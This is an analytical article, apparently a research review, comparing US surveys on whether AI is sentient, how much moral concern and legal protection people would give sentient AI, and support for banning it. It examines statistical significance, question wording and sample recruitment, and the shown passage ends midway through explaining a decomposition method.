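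The 2021 figure, 75% of 1,232 people, is 924 people, and the 2026 figure, 64% of 1,344, is about 860. Together that makes 1,784 of 2,576 people, so the combined proportion, *p*, is 0.693. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is √(0.693 × 0.307 × (1/1,232 + 1/1,344)) = 0.0182, or about 1.8 percentage points. The actual difference is 11 points, so *z* is 11 ÷ 1.82, or about 6. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred million comparisons.

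That calculation assumes two separate random samples in which everyone gave an opinion and every answer counted equally. The samples are separate, but the other assumptions are wrong. In 2021 an average of 17% of respondents had no opinion on items of this kind. Weighting also made that wave's estimates considerably less precise. Pauketat and colleagues put its effective sample size at 942, meaning that 942 unweighted respondents would give the same precision.

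Taking 83% of 942 leaves about 780 people for 2021. If the 2026 sample lost precision at the same rate and had as many people without an opinion, it shrinks to about 850. The same formula then gives a *z* of 4.8, and the fall is 11 points, give or take about 4. Chance alone is still very unlikely to produce a fall this large, even for one result picked from 86 questions.

The result for legal rights is less clear. The same cautious calculation gives a *z* of about 2.6 for the fall from 37% to 31%. That would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but it might not be after a strict correction for dozens of others.

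Neither calculation can rule out that the opt-in panels supplied a different kind of person in 2026.

### The rise announced in 2023

Three years earlier, by contrast, the institute's AIMS researchers reported in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*, that expectations of harm from AI, moral concern for AI and mind perception had all increased since 2021. Their academic paper, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), also reported significant increases in moral concern and mind perception.

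The rise in "moral concern" reported in these announcements was measured with the sliders for particular kinds of AI. The agreement items, which covered respect, legal rights and so on, showed no significant change, though some fell slightly. Agreement that sentient AI deserves respect went from 75% to 71%, which by the cautious method above gives a *z* of 1.8, just short of the usual threshold.

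The full 2023 report was more restrained than the summary. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices across the two waves and found significant changes in nine. They described opinion as largely consistent with 2021 and warned that two waves are weak evidence of a trend. The significant increases they named included perceived threat, mind perception, exposure to stories and news about AI, and the perceived likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years. Among the moral concern sliders, they named a significant increase only for animal-like companion robots. The median estimate of when AI would become sentient dropped from 10 years away to 5, but that change wasn't significant.

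Nine out of 93 is more impressive than it may look, because the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With no real change anywhere, 93 uncorrected tests at the 5% level would throw up four or five "significant" results by luck. The researchers used a false discovery rate correction, which aims to limit the share of false alarms among the results that pass. In its usual form it ranks the p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest and sets a cutoff for each:

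**cutoff for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k ÷ number of tests**

With 93 tests in one batch, the ninth-smallest p-value would need to be below 0.05 × 9 ÷ 93, or about 0.005. In the academic paper, a comparison with a p-value of 0.046, which would count as significant alone, missed the corrected cutoff. So the 2023 rises were probably not just chance results from running many tests.

Differences in wording may explain why the slider scores rose in 2023 while answers to the agreement items held steady. The agreement items specify that the AI is sentient, while the sliders leave respondents to judge how much each kind of AI can feel. If talking to ChatGPT, or reading about it, made people think AI had more of a mind, their slider scores would rise even if their views on how to treat a sentient being stayed the same. On this reading, the 2023 rise reflected a brief increase in how much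 of a mind people thought AI had, rather than greater generosity towards sentient AI.

### What later waves did to it

According to Sentience Institute, more people saw AI as experiencing emotions and having feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 these ratings had returned to their 2021 level. People also reported feeling less socially connected to AI.

Because these questions ask about current AI, respondents in 2021 and 2026 were rating very different systems. The 2026 systems can hold long conversations and work for hours unaided, yet respondents attributed about as much feeling to them as to the 2021 systems. Fluency alone evidently doesn't persuade the public that AI has feelings. The institute announced this reversal for emotions and feelings, whereas the 2023 report had singled out analytical thinking as the mental capacity whose ratings rose. It would be odd if ratings for analytical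 thinking had also fallen back.

The label "moral concern" has covered two measures with different trends. Slider ratings rose between 2021 and 2023, while agreement with the items on respect and welfare standards drifted down over the same period and then fell further by 2026. The 2026 announcement reports that moral concern decreased, and its text illustrates this with the agreement items. Agreement with the respect item fell 4 points between 2021 and 2023 and 7 more by 2026. The second drop is significant by itself (*z* is about 3.1 on a cautious estimate).

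In January 2026, after the institute had run the 2024 and 2025 waves, Pauketat still summarised the published findings by writing that perceptions of mind and moral concern had "significantly increased from 2021 to 2023". That is accurate for the 2021 and 2023 waves, but a reader could easily take it to mean that American opinion was still moving in that direction, and by November 2026 it was clearly moving the other way.

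### A finding that failed, or opinion that changed?

When a later wave gives a different answer, it is tempting to say that the original finding failed to replicate. But a survey in 2026 can't replicate a claim about 2023, any more than today's temperature can show that last week's thermometer was broken. The public may have warmed to AI after ChatGPT appeared and then cooled. Or it may never have warmed, and the 2023 sample simply contained more people who were sympathetic to AI. A change between two waves mixes several things:

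**observed change = real change in opinion + change in who answers + change in what people take the question to mean + luck**

Significance tests deal only with the last of these. The best evidence on whether the 2023 rise was real would be another sample from the spring of 2023 that answered the same questions. The 2023 supplement comes close, since it surveyed 1,099 new people between May and July. But it asked about the minds of large language models, where the main survey asked about "robots/AIs", and it dropped the word "sentient" from the items on respect and legal rights. It did repeat the question on whether any current AI is sentient, and the results were about the same as in 2021. This fits the idea that mind perception rose because people gave higher ratings on a slider, not because more of them came to believe that some current AI is sentient.

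Interviewing the same people again would show more clearly whether opinions have changed. If Ruth, the imaginary respondent from earlier, gives AI a 60 for feelings in one year and a 40 in the next, a change of sample can't explain the drop. IWM Tübingen, a German institute, is using this design to study attitudes to AI more generally. According to the consent form for its *AI Trends Wave5 Survey*, the survey is the fifth of six in a year, and the same respondents are invited back about two months later. A weakness of such panels is that people who keep coming back may differ from those who drop out.

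AIMS also asks respondents to rate animals and the environment on the moral circle statement, which provides another check. Since 2021, no event comparable to ChatGPT's release has affected opinion about animals. A general change in the sample, or in people's patience with moral questions, would therefore be a good explanation for the 11-point fall in agreement about AI if agreement about animals fell too, and a poor one if it held steady. Anyone can make this comparison with the public data from the released waves.

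The 2021 baseline is particularly open to doubt because Pauketat and colleagues had trouble filling some of their quotas, including those for income and education, and had to weight the answers more heavily to compensate. The design effect, which measures the precision lost to weighting, was 1.31 in 2021, 1.05 in 2023 and 1.07 in 2024, where 1 means no loss. The 2021 sample was therefore a worse match for the population before weighting, and it may also have been unusual in ways the census doesn't record. In 2024, two samples surveyed in the same weeks differed by 9 points on the ban, so recruitment can produce gaps nearly as large as the five-year trends.

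Still, an unusual 2021 sample can't fully explain the decline, because most of the fall in respect and all of the fall in support for legal rights came after 2023. Support for a ban also kept rising from one wave to the next. The agreement items most likely reflect a real fall in sympathy since 2023. It is much less certain that sympathy really rose before then, because the rise depends on a single high wave.

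### Two figures for the ban in 2023

Published accounts give two figures for support for a ban on sentient AI in 2023, 62% and 69%. Both are correct, but they come from different surveys. Support was 61.5% in the main 2023 wave and 69.5% in the supplement, which *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes in full. Both surveys used the same statement, which backed "a global ban" on developing sentience in robots and AIs, and both figures exclude people with no opinion.

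The two surveys used the same kind of panels at nearly the same time, and the 8-point gap is too large to attribute to chance (a conservative estimate of *z* is about 3.6). The most likely cause is the context in which the statement appeared. In the main survey, it appeared among statements about protecting sentient AI from exploitation and harm. The supplement was about risk and safety, and included the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction", which may have made a ban more appealing. This explanation is unproven because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two questionnaires.

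The choice of figure changes the story considerably:

| Comparison | Apparent change |
|---|---|
| Main 2021 (58%) to main 2023 (62%) | up 4 points |
| Main 2021 (58%) to 2023 supplement (69%) | up 11 points |
| Main 2023 (62%) to main 2026 (69%) | up 7 points |
| 2023 supplement (69%) to main 2026 (69%) | no change |

Only the comparisons between main waves keep the questionnaire constant. They show support rising steadily, from 58% to 62%, 66% and 69%. These figures may not be firm, because asking the question in a different questionnaire, as the supplement did, shifted the answer by about as much as it changed over three years.

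In 2021, 58% of respondents with an opinion supported the ban, but 17% of all respondents had no opinion. Support among all respondents was therefore about 48% (58% × 0.83), just short of a majority.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the first wave, the AIMS researchers recorded predictions for 77 items, giving each a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained about 62 of the 77 results, but theirs contained 53. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers guessed too low on 18 items and too high on six.

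In March 2022, after the fieldwork but before anyone outside the team had seen the results, the institute asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to predict the public's answers to five of the questions. Between 30 and 47 forecasters responded to each question. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) compares their predictions with the public's answers.

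| Item | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | 2021 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban on developing sentience in AI | 24% | 13% to 38% | 58% |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AI | 15% | 8% to 25% | 37% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 4% | 2% to 7% | 30% |
| AI may harm future generations | 66% | 53% to 78% | 69% |
| Sentient AI could ever be possible | 39% | 27% to 51% | 35% |

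The forecasters did well on threat and on whether sentient AI is possible, but badly on everything else. They underestimated how much people would say they cared about AI, and greatly underestimated support for stopping it. In later waves, support for legal rights has fallen to 31%, which is still double the forecast, and support for a ban has risen even further above the forecast.

Forecasters may have guessed too low partly because they overlooked that the percentages leave out "no opinion" answers, which raises every figure. But with those respondents included, the 2021 figures are still 48% for the ban, 32% for legal rights and 27% for AI welfare, all far above the forecasts.

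A more plausible explanation is that people tend to agree with statements in surveys. All four items on which the forecasters guessed too low asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. The one they guessed too high, on whether sentient AI is possible, offered "yes", "no" and "not sure". A tendency to agree would produce this pattern. It would also help explain why 30% of people with an opinion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs was one of the most important social issues in the world. Five questions are too few to prove this, and Metaculus users may just not know many people outside their own circles. But the gap between the forecasts and the 2021 results is probably evidence of problems with the questions as well as the forecasts.

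Since 2021, agreement with the statements about respect, welfare standards and legal rights fell, while agreement with those about threat and a ban rose. Yes-saying can't explain this trend, because if respondents had become more or less agreeable, agreement with every statement would have moved in the same direction.

### Why did sympathy fall?

The researchers attribute the change to fear of AI. Pauketat, who leads the survey, told the institute's readers in 2026 that Americans increasingly worry about harm from AI and react against including sentient AIs in the moral circle "as if they were already here". Anthis told Gault that AI is no longer just science fiction for most people, and blamed the backlash on job losses, data centres and "slop" (low-quality AI-made content).

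Pauketat and colleagues had suspected such a trade-off since the first waves. In the 2023 supplement, they found two clusters of attitudes. People who saw AI as threatening also tended to see a risk of extinction and to favour bans. They also tended to trust AI less, attribute less mind to language models and care less about how people treated them. The timing also roughly fits a trade-off, because perceived threat had already risen by 2023 and most of the fall in respect came afterwards.

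The correlation between fear of AI and lower sympathy for it is weak evidence that one causes the other. Fearful people in a single survey are less sympathetic on average, but both attitudes could come from something else, such as a general dislike of technology companies. Low sympathy could also lead to fear, since a person who thinks of AI as a mere object might find it easier to call it dangerous. The link also varies with the question asked. In the 2021 data, caution about AI was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AI, although more cautious people did expect AI welfare to matter less in the future. Pauketat and colleagues say the question needs experiments.

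Another possible explanation is that people's principles have stayed the same but they now imagine something different when they read "sentient robots/AIs." In 2021, a respondent may have thought of a sympathetic android from a film. In 2026, the same person may think of a customer-service chatbot. Respondents are still told to suppose that the machine can suffer, but that is harder when they use it every week and consider it software. One 2026 respondent quoted by the institute wrote that "AI tools are non-living tools that don't have the capacity to experience feelings." That person was rejecting the premise of the questions, and disagreement from such respondents doesn't show what they think a suffering machine is owed.

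This is close to Pauketat's remark about people reacting as if sentient AIs were already here, but it has different implications. Reassuring people about safety might restore their sympathy if fear is the cause, but would do little if the cause is a new mental image. In that case, the falling numbers would also be weaker evidence about the moral circle than they seem.

The sliders could help separate the two explanations. People have learned something about language algorithms and personal assistants from everyday use of chatbots, but nothing about digital copies of human brains. If concern has dropped for assistants and language algorithms but not for copied brains, the changed picture is the better explanation. A general fear of AI should lower concern for all of them.

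The survey panels may also have got worse, since enough AI bots among the respondents could shift a percentage without any human changing an opinion. Estimates of how common bots are vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covered a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Zhang and colleagues, discussed earlier, found signs of bots far more often on most of the panels they checked.

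Bots could have exaggerated the decline by a point or two, but they are unlikely to have caused it. Suppose that 75% of human respondents still agreed in 2026 that sentient AI deserves respect, and that every bot disagreed. Bots would then have to make up about 15% of the answers to bring the total down to 64%, since 0.75 × 0.85 is about 0.64. Only the worst panels in either study reach that level, and it isn't obvious why a chatbot would always disagree.

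## Do other surveys find the same?

The AIMS results support three claims about Americans: a sizeable minority thinks some current AI is sentient, a large share would protect a sentient AI, and most want to ban sentient AI. The Sentience Institute wrote the questions behind all three claims, but other teams have asked about the same topics using their own questions and definitions, so their surveys are conceptual replications.

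The survey teams overlap a little. Ali Ladak, who co-wrote the first AIMS reports, has also published with Lucius Caviola, who helped design the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. AIMS shares no authors with the other two main surveys discussed here, one by Martínez and Winter and the other by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming.

### How many people think AI is sentient now?

In 2026, 17% of the Sentience Institute's respondents said that some current AI is sentient. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, about half of the public sample instead gave a probability that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16%. At least a quarter of these people answered 0%, and at least a quarter answered 25% or more. The 582 AI researchers in the same study were more doubtful, with a median of 1% and an average of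 12%.

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) took a third approach in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. They surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and two-thirds attributed at least some degree of consciousness to it. The headline of the University of Waterloo's press statement, *Is AI conscious?*, included the answer "Most people say yes".

In a follow-up study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) used a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). A person who picks 2 counts as attributing "some" consciousness to ChatGPT, even though they may only have meant that they couldn't rule it out, or may dislike choosing the very end of a scale.

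A low score is easier to interpret when people also rate something that surely feels nothing. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US adults each rate about half of 26 entities, including 14 AIs, a rock, an ant and an adult human. Two of the questions were about how far each entity could experience pleasure and pain. On average, people rated ChatGPT about the same as the rock. Even the highest-rated AI, a robot dog called Jennie, scored far below the ant.

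The two-thirds figure has no such baseline, so part of it may reflect answers that people would also give about a rock. But the studies are compatible, because Ladak, Wilks and colleagues asked about pleasure and pain, while Colombatto and Fleming asked about conscious experience of any kind.

### One public, three headlines

"17% say yes", "the median probability is 5%" and "two-thirds attribute at least some experience" sound like three different countries. They could easily describe the same one. Imagine 100 people who each have an opinion about how likely it is that some current AI is sentient, and who also answer a plain yes-or-no question:

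| Number of people | Chance they give | Answer to "Is any current AI sentient?" |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0% | No |
| 12 | 5% | No |
| 10 | 5% | Not sure |
| 15 | 15% | Not sure |
| 13 | 25% | Not sure |
| 17 | 60% | Yes |

In this invented public of 100 people, 17 say yes, 45 say no and 38 are not sure, matching the percentages in the main 2024 AIMS sample. The median chance they give is 5%, and 67 of them give a chance above zero. Even the average, 16.8%, is close to the 16.3% that Dreksler and colleagues found.

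The numbers in the table were chosen to fit, so they don't prove that the American public looks like this, but they do show that the three results can all be correct. The real surveys also asked about different things, and it is easier to believe that some AI is sentient than that ChatGPT is. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues report that in one 2023 survey in the AIMS series, 20% of respondents thought at least one existing AI was sentient, but 10% thought ChatGPT was.

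The three measures can also move separately. Suppose the 22 people who gave a 5% chance read some news and raise it to 20%. The median rises from 5% to 20%, but the share who say yes may well stay at 17%, since people who give a 20% chance are still unlikely to say yes. The share above zero stays at 67%. The steady AIMS figure is therefore compatible with considerable changes in opinion among people who would never have said yes.

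### What do people expect later?

Dreksler and colleagues found that the public's median probability rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while the AI researchers' medians were 25% and 70%. These figures come from respondents who were randomly assigned to give probabilities for fixed dates. The others entered the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

The public's median answers to this version were 2030, 2050 and 2075. The typical respondent who was given dates thought there was a 60% chance by 2100, while the typical respondent who was given probabilities thought there would be a 90% chance by 2075. The two formats gave similar results for when the chance reaches 50%, with no statistically significant difference, but their results differed for higher probabilities.

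The likely cause is that people who had to type a year could not answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues asked everyone for the chance that an AI with subjective experience would never exist, the public's median answer was 25%, and a quarter of the public said 70% or higher. Someone with that view cannot sensibly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. The 60% figure for 2100 is therefore safer to quote, though the middle half of the public's answers ranged from 24% to 95%.

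Other surveys also find that people are unsure. Dreksler and colleagues cite Ladak and Caviola's *Digital sentience skepticism* (2025) among several studies in which people doubted that current AI systems had experiences but didn't rule out that future ones might. When YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually develop consciousness, no more than 28% chose any one answer.

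The public and the AI researchers differed little, which is a little surprising. A test that combined both question formats found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts, although the researchers were less inclined to say "never". Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not mention the topic, so strong views about machine consciousness are unlikely to have prompted people to respond. More than three-quarters of those who took part worked or studied in universities, and PhD students were the largest group among those who gave an academic position, so the sample does not represent the people who run the leading AI companies.

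### Outside the United States

The largest international source is the Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can take part in decisions about AI. The project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

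That is twice the AIMS figure, but the question covers two experiences. Someone who once felt understood by a chatbot can say yes without having any view on consciousness. People can also feel that an AI is conscious without believing that it is. The Collective Intelligence Project's annual summary, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports that one in three people "believe that their AI might be conscious". If this figure comes from the same question, the summary presents a passing impression as a belief. Even if people do hold this belief, "might be" is closer to Colombatto and Fleming's "at least some" than to the "yes" in AIMS.

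Questions that ask two things at once are common. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, asked whether AI is "capable of thinking and being conscious". Many people presumably believe that AI can think but isn't conscious, and they can't answer this question accurately.

The Global Dialogues also found large differences between cultures. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93% to 100% of participants agreed with a statement that they would always see AI as a well-oiled machine and did not believe in its consciousness, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe.

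No gap in the American data is close to that size, and the small sample is a reason for caution. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. That is around 900 people a round, or about 13 per country if every country took part each time. For a group of 20 people, the formula for the margin of error gives 22 points either way. A gap of more than 70 points is still too big to be luck, but translation and differences in who joins an online consultation in each place could have contributed to it. It would also be odd if four in five Southern Europeans really rejected a sceptical view that so many Americans hold. The finding needs to be replicated with several hundred people in each country before anyone builds on it.

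### How much protection?

In 2021, *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* reported a survey in which 1,061 US adults rated how much the law should protect nine groups, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). Sentient AI averaged 50, just ahead of corporations at 48 and well behind animals at 73, the environment at 85 and people in the respondent's own country at 94.

An average of 50 on such a scale could mean that everyone wants moderate protection, or that half the public wants a lot and half wants none. Based on the published margin of error, answers about sentient AI had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 31 points. If people had picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random, it would have been about 29. For answers about people in the respondent's own country, it was only about 13. Respondents therefore came close to a consensus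 on protecting people in their own country, but not on protecting sentient AI.

Respondents also estimated how much the law protects each group already, and gave sentient AI 24. Martínez and Winter point out that the desired level is about twice the current one, and suggest that people may see AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups. This conclusion depends on dividing one number by the other, which produces large ratios whenever the starting point is low. Subtraction gives a different picture:

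| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 44 |
| People in the far future | 25 | 63 | 38 |
| People in the near future | 34 | 70 | 36 |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 32 |
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 32 |
| People in other countries | 39 | 68 | 29 |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | −32 |

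By this measure, people wanted a bigger increase for six of the other eight groups. It is also unclear what respondents had in mind when they rated the law's current protection of a being that most of them didn't think existed.

On legal status, 33% of respondents endorsed personhood for sentient AI and 35% endorsed its right to bring a lawsuit. These results have a different weakness. "Person" is a technical term in law, and only 80% of respondents agreed that at least some people in other countries are "persons". Presumably very few Americans think that foreigners aren't people, so the term must have confused some respondents. The low ranking of AI is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. In the same study, liberals were more willing than conservatives to support personhood and general protection for sentient AI, but there was no significant political difference on lawsuits.

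### Duties before rights

Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, then to say whether they agreed with statements about how it should be treated and how it should behave. About 340 members of the public and 230 AI researchers answered. Where the percentages below don't add up to 100, the remaining respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know".

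| The AI system should ... | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 81% |
| be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% |
| be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 24% | 48% |
| have "computing rights", such as updates and energy | 49% | 29% | 35% |
| be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 33% | 43% |
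| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% |
| have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% |
| be free from the control of others | 33% | 51% | 29% |

People are more willing to give sentient AI responsibilities than freedoms. They would hold it accountable for its actions, but half would not let it act outside someone else's control. Similarly, 85% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's 2026 AIMS survey wanted AI to be subservient to humans.

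Three teams, each using different wording, found levels of support for AI rights within 4 points of each other. In AIMS, 32% supported legal rights in 2021, counting people with no opinion in the total. Martínez and Winter found 33% and 35%, and Dreksler and colleagues found 36% for civil and political rights, also as shares of everyone who answered. Few findings in this field have held up so well, though the closeness may be partly a coincidence.

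Support for respect was 49% in the table and 71% in the 2023 AIMS data, but the gap may come from how the questions were asked rather than a failure to replicate. Being "treated the same as other people" is a much stronger demand than respect, and people who were torn could choose a middle answer, which AIMS doesn't offer. Among those who took a side, 60% agreed. The same calculation for legal protection from harm gives 63%, similar to the 59% who supported welfare standards for sentient AI in the first AIMS wave. A separate study of robot rights by Lima and colleagues, however, found only weak support for protection from cruelty, according to a summary by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues.

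Dreksler and colleagues came closest to measuring moral concern when they asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For AI systems with subjective experience, 43% of the public agreed and 32% disagreed. Agreement was 49% for businesses and 91% for both animals and the environment.

The researchers also asked about AI systems *without* subjective experience, and 22% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of those for their own sake. This result is hard to interpret, because a thing that experiences nothing has no welfare in the ordinary sense. However, the survey's definition of welfare also covered "rights" and "interests", and a few respondents may have had philosophical reasons for agreeing. Others probably agreed out of habit or didn't notice the word "without". The 22% is still a useful baseline. Agreement was about 21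 points higher, at 43%, for AI systems with subjective experience, so perhaps half of that 43% reflects a view about beings that can experience things.

Support for protecting a sentient AI is also weak evidence of when people would start protecting one. When members of the public were asked how confident they would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, the median answer was 67%. Their median estimate of the chance that any such system existed was far lower for 2024, at 5%, and still lower than 67% for 2100, at 60%. This comparison is rough because the medians come from different questions, and many individuals would set a lower threshold. But someone can sincerely agree that a sentient AI deserves protection and still treat every actual AI as a tool for life, because they never become confident enough that one is sentient.

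### The disagreement over bans

The two main surveys conflict on bans. Support for a ban on developing sentience in AI was 62% in the main AIMS wave of 2023 and 66% in late 2024. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public wanted governments to ban AI systems with subjective experience. They note the contrast with AIMS.

Part of the gap comes from how the percentages are calculated. AIMS offers no middle answer and leaves out people with no opinion, while Dreksler and colleagues' 31% is a share of everyone who answered. The last column below makes their results more comparable to those from AIMS by counting only people who agreed or disagreed.

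| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Agree, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban its development and deployment | 31% | 21% | 41% | 7% | 43% |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% | 26% | 27% | 7% | 60% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 19% | 31% | 9% | 57% |
| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | 44% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 63% |

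This raises support for a ban from 31% to 43%, which is still about 20 points below AIMS. The middle answer can't fully explain the remaining gap either. If it hadn't been offered and everyone who chose "neither" had agreed with the ban, support among people with an opinion would have been (31 + 21) ÷ 93, or 56%. Even this very generous assumption leaves support below both AIMS figures.

The wording is a more promising explanation. The AIMS statement is in favour of "a global ban" but doesn't specify who would impose it. Dreksler and colleagues' statement begins "Governments should ban", which may put off people who distrust governments. The word "global" could matter too, since some people may favour a ban that binds every country but see little point in one that binds only their own. When Dreksler and colleagues instead asked whether developers should avoid building such systems, the share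 who agreed, among those who took a side, rose to 63%, which is within the AIMS range. Many people who support a global ban in the survey may want nobody to build sentient AI, without having a particular law in mind.

The surrounding questions also differed. Dreksler and colleagues showed each respondent seven statements drawn at random from fourteen, several of which proposed milder measures, such as regulation and safeguards. Worried respondents who had already agreed to regulation may have felt less need to support a ban. The nearby policy questions in AIMS include other global bans, on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids.

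Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This may have raised the AIMS figure, because the AIMS items on bans are all worded in the same direction. Dreksler and colleagues included statements worded in opposite directions. They found that 41% agreed that governments should discourage these systems, and 48% disagreed that governments should encourage them. If the tendency to agree had produced much of this opposition, opposition would have shrunk when the statement was reversed, but it grew slightly. The tendency therefore can't explain much of the caution in their data.

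The definitions could raise or lower support for a ban. Someone who wants a ban to prevent suffering has less reason to want one for a machine that merely sees, which would count as having subjective experience but not as sentient. People may also react differently to the terms themselves, because "sentient" is a word from science fiction and "subjective experience" sounds more academic. There is no direct evidence for either effect.

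Finally, Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample through Prolific, while AIMS mostly uses other panels. In 2024, the choice of panel alone shifted the answer to the AIMS question by 9 points. That could explain a substantial part of the remaining gap, but not all of it. Because the surveys differ in all of these ways at once, it is impossible to say how many points each difference accounts for.

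Surveys conflict much less about caution in general. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 66% of the public wanted AI with subjective experience regulated immediately, and 85% wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. The safeguards statement didn't specify whom the safeguards would protect, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were thinking of harm to humans or to the AI. Polls about AI as a whole show a similar preference for restraint. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AI researchers are less supportive of a ban than the public, with 15% in favour of banning AI with subjective experience and 66% against.

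### Where the teams agree

| Claim | AIMS | Other teams | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sizeable minority thinks some current AI is sentient | 17% to 20% say yes, depending on the survey | Dreksler and colleagues: median chance of 5%, but at least a quarter of people say 25% or more. Colombatto and Fleming: two-thirds attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT | Yes, though the size of the minority depends on the measure |
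| About a third would give sentient AI legal rights | 32% of everyone asked in 2021 | Martínez and Winter: 33% for personhood, 35% for lawsuits. Dreksler and colleagues: 36% for civil and political rights | Yes, closely |
| A large share would protect sentient AI | 59% backed welfare standards in 2021, 51% in 2026 | Dreksler and colleagues: 48% for legal protection, 28% against. Martínez and Winter: average of 50 out of 100 | Yes, at around half the public |
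| Most people want to ban sentient AI | 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 | Dreksler and colleagues: 31% for a government ban, or 43% of those who took a side | No |
| Most people want some form of caution | Majorities for a ban in every wave | Dreksler and colleagues: 66% for regulation now, 85% for safeguards now | Yes |
| Belief in conscious AI differs greatly between cultures | US respondents only | Collective Intelligence Project: gaps of more than 70 points between regions | Only one team has reported it |

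## Does the result depend on who is recruited?

AIMS and the survey by Dreksler and colleagues differ in their findings on bans, but they also recruited respondents from different sources. To test how much recruitment matters, the AIMS researchers gave the same questionnaire to two samples at the same time, in November and December 2024. The usual commercial panels, including Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo, supplied 1,099 US adults. Prolific supplied another 1,510 through its "representative sample" option, which uses quotas to limit how many people of each age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation can take part, so that the final mix resembles the population.

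Pauketat and colleagues found significant differences between the samples on 82% of the items. These are some of the most important:

| Result | Commercial panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 66% | 57% |
| Thinks some current AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Thinks no current AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Thinks sentient AI could ever be possible | 35% | 41% |
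| Average moral concern, from 1 to 5 | 2.94 | 2.51 |

With samples of this size, a difference of a little over 4 percentage points is enough to be significant on an evenly split question, so some of the differences on the 82% of items that differed significantly may be modest. But if both samples had come from the same population, only about 5% of the items would have differed significantly by chance.

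A team that had recruited only through Prolific would still have reported majority support for a ban among people with an opinion. But it would have reported that one in nine Americans thinks sentient AI already exists, rather than the one in six reported in AIMS.

### Who was in each sample?

| Trait | Commercial panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Has a bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
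| Did not finish high school | 10% | 1% |
| Has an income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
| Average politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |

Prolific's respondents were more educated, more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI, and they were about twice as likely to be vegetarian or vegan. The largest gap was in income. According to the census figures used in the study, 39% of Americans are in the top income group. The commercial panels had somewhat too many people from this group, and Prolific had hardly anyone from it.

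The researchers weighted the commercial sample on six traits, but weighted the Prolific sample only on age, sex and ethnicity, to match how Prolific recruits. The differences in education and income therefore remained. Weighting the Prolific sample on income would have been difficult, because each high earner would have to count about six times.

### How much of the gap do these differences explain?

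If Prolific's members answer differently because they are more liberal or use more AI, researchers could correct for that. To find out, Pauketat and colleagues used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed in the 1970s to study pay gaps. It divides the gap between two groups' averages into a part that comes from their make-up and a part that doesn't:

1. Within each sample, estimate how much the score changes with each trait when the other traits stay the same.
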